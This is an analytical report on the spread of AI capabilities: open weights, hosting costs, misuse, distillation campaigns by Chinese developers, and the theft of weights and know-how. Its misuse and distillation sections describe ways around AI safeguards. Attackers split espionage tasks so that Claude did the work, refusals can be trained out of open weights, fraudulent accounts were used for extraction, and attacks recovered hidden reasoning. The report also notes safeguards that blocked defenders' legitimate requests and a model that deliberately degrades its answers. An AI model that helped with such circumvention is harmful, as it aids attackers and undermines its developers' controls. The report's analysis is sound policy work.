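In the worked example, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, so a four-month lag puts the best open weights behind the leader by a factor of about 2.5. A rival with more than 40% of the leader's effective compute would gain nothing from those weights, because it could already train something better. A small developer with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would gain about three years.

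### Who builds on released weights

Alpaca started from LLaMA in 2023, while Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO all started from Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. Businesses have also turned to Chinese models, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from China, though Nvidia's Nemotron is one exception. Meta has moved from Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark.

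RedMonk cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese models handled 4.5% of business customers' tokens there in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around for low prices, so the share in the whole market may be much smaller. Also, some Chinese models are closed, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through an API.

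Download counts would miss most of this use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Automated tests may also inflate the counts by downloading the same file every day.

Much of the growth may have come from open models becoming good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything of economic value, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. RedMonk defines "good enough" as matching the leading closed models of November 2025, and thinks open models reached that level between April and July 2026. If so, a release that makes open models good enough for paid work can matter far more than one that improves them by the same amount but leaves them just short of that level.

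Some companies adapt the weights to their own work. The payments firm Ramp and the accounting firm EY are training Nvidia's open models further on financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Nvidia's models draw heavily on Chinese open-weight models, as described earlier, so a release in China can benefit an American accountant through another developer's product.

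Developers are also attaching more conditions to the weights of their best models. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba lets anyone use the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. RedMonk finds that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

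### What it takes to run a trillion weights

Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights and uses about 55 billion of them for each token. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 20 but saves no memory, because all the weights have to be ready on the chips in case the next token uses a different 55 billion.

At one byte per weight, Ergo takes up 1,100 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so eight hold 1,128. That leaves under 30 gigabytes for the software and the text the model is working on, which is too little for serious use. A buyer would need 16 chips, which would cost about $512,000 at the price quoted earlier for DeepSeek v3's hardware, not including servers. Renting 16 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day. Newer chips hold more, so a buyer would need fewer.

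Most people would find it cheaper to pay someone else to run the model. AISI estimated that one of its simulated attacks, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own API prices, compared with about $85 on Claude Opus. A customer would have to run 25 such attacks a day on GLM-5.2 to spend as much as it costs to rent those 16 chips.

However, a hosting company can log requests and cut customers off, much as a closed developer can. A criminal who wants to use the best open model unmonitored has to buy the hardware or rent it from a company that doesn't look at what its customers run.

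One way to reduce the cost is to use a smaller version of the model that stores each weight less precisely. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight instead of two, which halves the memory, and still reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Half a byte per weight would bring Ergo down to 550 gigabytes, but rounding the weights that heavily is more likely to cause mistakes.

The other way is to use a model with fewer weights. At half a byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up less than 14 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. So someone with a good home computer is up to a year behind the frontier, rather than three or four months.

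The loss from using a smaller model can be hard to detect in test scores. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 146.1 on the index with 397 billion weights and 144.9 with 35 billion, a difference well within the margin of error. But a smaller model has less room to store facts, and if it is slightly less reliable, its errors can add up over a task with many steps. An index made mostly of short questions may not capture either problem.

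### Misuse with and without the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude, a closed model, in an espionage campaign. They broke complex attacks into smaller pieces and had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which calls the campaign the first documented case of large-scale AI-run espionage. Because the attackers' requests had passed through Anthropic's servers, the company could study them, close accounts and tell the public.

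Misuse of open-weight models is less well documented. WormGPT, a fraud program built on GPT-J, became known because its makers were selling it. A group that uses a downloaded model only for its own attacks has no need to advertise, and the model's developer never sees its requests. Victims may find the malware or phishing email, but these seldom show which model produced them. AISI notes that people can run copies of open weights on private systems where nobody can monitor them.

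The number of reported cases depends as much on detection as on use. Suppose criminals run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with open ones. If developers detect 20% of the closed-model campaigns and investigators identify the model in 2% of the open-model campaigns, the public record will contain 20 closed-model cases and two open-model cases. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how equal misuse could produce a tenfold difference in reported cases.

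Detection may not explain the whole difference. Closed models are more capable, and an attacker with a stolen account or a convincing cover story may risk getting caught to get better help. Closed models may therefore actually be misused more often, at least for difficult attacks.

Controlled tests avoid the problem of detection, but they show only what attackers could do. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can read the code and work out what it repairs. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and the model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

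Low prices also let an attacker try more often. AISI calculated that a task both models solved every time would cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. About 45 attempts with the open model would therefore cost as much as one with the closed model. As with gpt-oss, repeated attempts help more with searching code for flaws than with attacking a live system.

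The safeguards in open models are weak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for attack code without stating a malicious purpose. Someone with the weights can also train the refusals away. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI has limited its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers and can control access to it for as long as it likes.

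Strict safeguards can also stop defenders from using a model. @IT reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM instead.

### Coding tools, and cutting rivals off from them

A coding assistant is a finished product, but other AI developers use it to build their own models. The trials described earlier measured how much such tools speed up individual programmers. For a rival developer, it matters more how much of the extra work ends up in a finished product.

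A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, suggests that much of the extra coding done with AI does not lead to more released software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use it. AI developers also need chips for their experiments, so faster programming may only lengthen the queue for chips.

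Developers can withdraw access to models they host, but not weights that a rival has already downloaded. After SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought the AI code editor Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

How much a cut-off hurts depends on the alternatives. A code editor can offer several companies' models, so its users can keep working if one supplier cuts it off. If every closed developer did so, the editor would have to rely on open models. In October, Artificial Analysis ran a private coding test that counts a solution only if a project's maintainers would accept it. The best open model scored 28% and the best closed model 46%. Losing access to all the closed models would therefore still hurt difficult work, though less than if there were no good open models.

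### What the US commerce department expected

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US commerce department, concluded in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that open weights alone might bring limited benefits to people who lack compute, data and skilled staff. It thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition among developers of the most advanced models, but could help smaller companies build products. It also noted that dominant companies might cut off API access to start-ups that threatened them, and that open models would reduce the harm if they did.

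Its view of product makers has held up well. Companies that can't train a large model themselves now adapt open ones or rent them by the token. Hosting companies have largely solved the shortage of compute for these users, so NTIA's warning about missing resources applies less to them than to people who want to train their own models.

The evidence is more mixed at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places when Artificial Analysis revised its index, and both keep their best models closed. But the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese developers trail American companies by only about six and a half months, while researchers would expect a lag of 13 months based on the difference in computing power alone. It attributes much of this discrepancy to distillation.

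The short lag is consistent with NTIA's view, because the companies that achieved it, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had more than weights. They have skilled staff and train large models themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, roughly a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. Its training would take about four million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, and would cost $12 million at $3 an hour. A gift of $10 million would cover most of such a run, but not the experiments needed beforehand or the people who know how to do them.

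## How capabilities and know-how leave developers without a release

If 80,000 Hours is right that distillation explains much of why Chinese developers trail by so little, American companies have been strengthening their rivals just by selling access to closed models. Capabilities and know-how can also reach other developers when somebody steals files or employees change jobs or talk about their work. Most of the published figures on distillation come from the companies that accuse others of copying them.

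### What the American companies counted

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers who want it go through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and a reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies mostly wanted examples of coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

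Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic has now named seven Chinese developers, adding Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the original three.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
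|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |

Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data, because a coding assistant may send dozens of requests to finish one job. At 50 requests per job, Alibaba's total would come to about three million jobs, and a careful developer would discard many of those.

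Anthropic claims that Moonshot also used Claude to serve its own customers, forwarding almost 300,000 of their requests over ten days and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot could have kept those replies for training as well.

Infobae reported that Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training systems and to help with research on model design and training environments. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, work that developers otherwise pay experts to do or train a separate model for. So a rival can get data, grading and engineering labour from the same closed model. Only the data and grading would normally be called distillation, but the engineering help could matter just as much.

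There is also some doubt about who sent which requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with high confidence, using network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project describes the counts published up to June as lower bounds, but also as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

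OpenAI reported a far smaller campaign, aimed at model reasoning hidden from users. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first activity to early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it had completely stopped the campaign.

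Sixteen thousand prompts would be a tiny fraction of Anthropic's totals, but Sky-T1 learned to reason from only 17,000 examples, so 16,000 complete reasoning traces could be a valuable dataset. It is unknown whether anyone obtained that many. OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

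By November, according to OKDIARIO, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and had attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

The best evidence of how fast this route works comes from MiniMax. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start collecting a closed model's outputs for training within a day of its launch, while the best open models take months to reach the same level. MiniMax evidently thought the new outputs were worth having, but Anthropic could not measure how much they improved MiniMax's model.

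### What the accused companies and the Chinese government say

In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. By the end of September, OpenAI was blaming people working on Moonshot's behalf for a "core cluster" of the July activity. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's September accusations.

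China's commerce ministry rejected the American allegations on 9 September, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. But in private, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments. A US official gave this account in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

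The ministry is right that the technique is common. OpenAI encouraged customers to distil its models in October 2024 and gave them instructions, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). Interconnects adds that Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled OpenAI's models, which came up in the court case between Musk and OpenAI. American companies object specifically to customers using fake accounts and training competing models against the terms of service. Toner describes this as a breach of contract.

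That legal dispute has little effect on how much third parties gain, since a student model learns the same things from an answer whether or not it was authorised. But it does affect what developers and governments can do about distillation. In July Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation.

The Chinese documents show that distillation has spread well beyond a few leading companies. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in languages other than Chinese. Shanghai Jiao Tong later worked with the food-delivery company Meituan to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

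In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies also recommended distillation as a way to get cheaper AI into factories. They did not recommend copying American models, and a factory can just as easily use a distilled version of a Chinese one. These records are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but weaker evidence about the largest Chinese models, because most of the projects trained small models for particular jobs.

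### Is distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development?

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI made the strongest public claim about the effect of distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and claim that it considerably shortens development and lowers its cost.

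They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't compare a model trained on American outputs with one trained without them, or estimate how many months or dollars a company saved. Heavy spending on fake accounts shows that a company wants the data, but it can't show how well the company would have done without it.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek raise further doubts. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025.

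DeepSeek kept updating both of its models during 2025, so the list may refer to later versions. If it does, we can learn very little from it about how DeepSeek made the original R1, the release that alarmed American investors. The list also omits o1, the obvious model to distill when training one that reasons at length.

Moonshot's list is odd too, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic reports only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models. If that case is the Z.ai attempt on Fable that Infobae describes, Anthropic's September report doesn't support the agencies' claim about Moonshot. The agencies may have had other evidence that they couldn't publish.

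They have a better case for calling DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, but their reason, that it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, is weak. On the earlier estimate, even 800,000 examples would cost less than $100,000 to buy through an API, which would barely change the total. The larger omissions are salaries and all the experiments before the final run. Distilled data is valuable because of what it would cost to make without a teacher, and nobody has published a good estimate of that cost for DeepSeek.

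Test scores over time don't fit the "critical core" claim very well either. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap, estimated from a chart, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5.

The agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024. If they started then, they had little time to help narrow the gap by January 2025, and the gap grew over the following year, when the campaigns were supposedly expanding. But they may have started earlier, and the gap in 2025 might have been wider without distillation. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances of their own and that the cause of the narrowing can't be inferred from the narrowing alone.

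A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have an obvious interest in the answer. ByteDance is a more useful comparison because it claims to avoid distillation and admits that it trails the leading American companies. But it also differs from its competitors in many other ways, so its case is only weak evidence of how much distillation matters.

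If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 useful tokens, they would total about 755 billion tokens, or 4% of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba would still have had to do nearly all of the main training itself. However, the 4% could have a disproportionately large effect, as the 817 examples did in LIMO. The volume of data is therefore poor evidence for or against the agencies' claim.

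80,000 Hours estimates that the Chinese lag is about six and a half months shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. In the worked example, those months correspond to about 4.3 times the effective compute. If distillation explained half of them, it would have added a little over three months of progress, about as much as a method that halves compute needs. That would be a substantial gain for a company to get through customer accounts with its competitors, but its own chips, staff and methods would still be responsible for most of what its models can do.

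"Critical core" is thus a stronger description than the public evidence supports. Distillation probably still saves these companies a lot of time in later training, particularly for coding and tool use, where they concentrated their requests.

### What happened when defences improved

If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, Chinese models should improve more slowly once American companies make distillation harder. The events of 2026 come close to a natural experiment, in which researchers observe the effects of a change to one group that they didn't control.

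The early defences did little to reduce the volume. In February, Anthropic announced better detection, stricter account checks and information sharing. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign, which ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts. The September figures were larger, though better detection probably explains part of the increase.

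Defences built into the models may work better. According to Techzine, Fable 5 hides its actual reasoning and gives deliberately unhelpful answers when it detects attempted distillation, so the customer may collect many poor examples. Techzine therefore thinks the Alibaba campaign may not have succeeded. But Anthropic says that campaign used Opus 4.6 and 4.7, older models that may not have had the same defences.

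Z.ai's behaviour suggests that such defences change what a rival can get. It first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found the model's defences harder to get past, and switched to Opus 4.6. Infobae does not estimate how much the switch hurt Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks by June, so in that area Z.ai may have been left learning from a model no better than its own.

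OpenAI has published the most precise results, from internal tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports.

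OpenAI tested its own defences against attackers it chose, and real attackers may find another way. The tests also cover only hidden reasoning, and a customer can still collect final answers, summaries and working code. In the experiments described earlier, student models that learned from summaries did about as well as the others, or better, once they had enough further training. A 99.6% fall in successful attacks may therefore reduce what a rival learns by much less.

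Later Chinese models showed no visible slowdown by the end of November. OpenAI had shut down the July campaign by 28 July. Independent researchers had found similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Tom's Hardware reports that their attacks stopped working after they told the companies. Moonshot then released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached its level. Most tests of GLM-5.2 in June had found lags of four to seven months.

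This is weak evidence that the defences failed, because the lags come from different tests and Moonshot could have collected most of its data before August. Models that begin their later training in 2027 will be more informative, since their developers will have faced the new defences from the start.

Comparing companies would also help. Better defences should slow the companies that relied on American outputs more than those that didn't, especially in coding and tool use. If ByteDance began to catch up with Alibaba and Moonshot in those areas but not in others, distillation would be a likely explanation. If all three kept improving at the same rate, the "critical core" claim would look much weaker. But many Chinese models have published weights, so companies can learn from one another, which would make the comparison less clear.

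### What thieves have taken

CNAS lists industrial espionage alongside distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign computers as ways for Chinese developers to make up for American advantages. Publicly known cases of AI theft are rare, and the best documented one involved neither model weights nor training methods.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied thousands of confidential pages to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he was founding. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that join thousands of chips into a machine for training large models.

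Such files contain know-how from near the start of the chain. They could be worth a great deal to a company or government that builds data centres and designs its own chips, and almost nothing to anyone else. To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that anyone had used the files to build a better data centre. No public evidence shows that anyone did.

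Outsiders have stolen know-how as well. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details from employees' discussions of their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Nobody can say how much the stolen details would have helped a rival. A remark that one approach had failed, for example, might have saved a rival months of work, or the rival might already have known it.

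Weights have leaked through people who had permission to use them, as happened with the first LLaMA. A model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks were soon noticed because someone posted the files publicly. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own computers, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring.

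### Employees who move, and employees who talk

An engineer who changes jobs can take know-how to a rival without copying any files. Anthropic is the clearest example, since several of its founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. One commenter on Cottier's study guessed that they had matched GPT-3 by mid-2021. If so, a few experienced people with enough money did it in a year, while Meta took almost two years.

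Employees often move between the leading companies. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. That summer Meta recruited researchers from several rivals, and the press reported that some offers exceeded $100 million over several years.

An offer of that size for one person is ten times the donor's gift of $10 million. It suggests that Meta thought a top researcher's knowledge and judgement would be hard to buy in any other form. But pay is an imprecise measure of leaked know-how, because Meta was also paying for what these people would invent in future and for the harm their departure would do to a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs also takes years of skill away from the old employer, whereas a developer whose method is copied can still use it, so the gain to third parties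 as a whole is smaller than the gain to the new employer.

The law only partly prevents employees from taking know-how to competitors. Former employees may not take confidential documents, but they may use their general skills elsewhere, and California, where many leading developers have offices, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. If methods improve threefold a year, someone who waits that long arrives with seriously outdated techniques but the same ability to run a large project.

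Staff from American companies don't seem to have been essential to DeepSeek. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of its researchers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution and could have brought some know-how back. Even so, much of DeepSeek's skill must have come from published research and its own experiments.

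People who stay in their jobs can also reveal know-how in conversation. The report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 participants and identifies 44 ways such know-how can leak. The participants judged that valuable insights are often small enough to pass on by talking. An engineer might tell a friend that a certain kind of training data works, or merely that their team has stopped trying a method.

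A workshop of 20 experts can produce a good list of possible leaks, but it can't show how often they happen. Conversations leave no record that an investigator could count. A rival that adopts the same method may have heard about it, read a paper that suggested something similar, or thought of it independently.

### Should developers protect weights or know-how first?

RAND has published expert judgement on both assets. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer to get its weights. They also set out five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states, which they thought would take years to reach. The difference between the 38 entries in this list and the 44 in the other is not meaningful, because either list could be made longer by dividing its entries more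 finely.

They concentrate on weights because a model's weights are the product of all the expensive compute, data and research that went into training it. Running a stolen copy is comparatively cheap.

Weights are also easier to guard than know-how. A model like Amazon's Ergo takes up 1,100 gigabytes. If a developer capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, copying the model out would take nearly 13 days, which gives security staff some time to notice. A training method can fit in a text message, and researchers have to know it to do their work, while hardly any of them need their own copy of the weights.

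Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that training secrets mattered more than weights at the time, because developers were discovering the methods for much more powerful systems, whose weights did not exist yet. He estimated that stealing the secrets could help China as much as making its training cluster ten times larger.

In the worked example, a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth about 310 days, and it carries over to every later model while the secrets stay useful. Someone who stole the leader's weights would be only about four months ahead of anyone using the best open model. On these figures, a country with large data centres should prefer the secrets, but a criminal group has no use for a training method and should prefer the weights.

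Aschenbrenner's factor of ten is a guess about a whole collection of secrets. A single conversation would reveal much less, and rivals would soon learn or rediscover some of the secrets on their own. Both sides would presumably agree on guarding the weights of a model that greatly speeds up AI research, since Banerjee makes an exception for such a model, though he otherwise thinks stolen weights are of little use.

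So the disagreement is partly about who the thief is and how close developers are to automating their own research. It is also about how much security slows research. A developer can restrict the weights to a few well-guarded machines without much delay, but to keep its methods secret it has to stop colleagues from telling each other what works. A company that does this thoroughly may lose more from repeating mistakes than it would have lost from leaks. It could still protect a few of its most valuable methods this way, especially those a competitor would be unlikely to find soon.

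As long as a rival can distil a good part of what a model does by paying for its answers, stealing the weights for that purpose is hardly worth the risk. If the new defences cut off the supply of reasoning traces, weights will become more attractive to steal, because a thief can use them to generate any number of traces in private, without an account that the developer could close.
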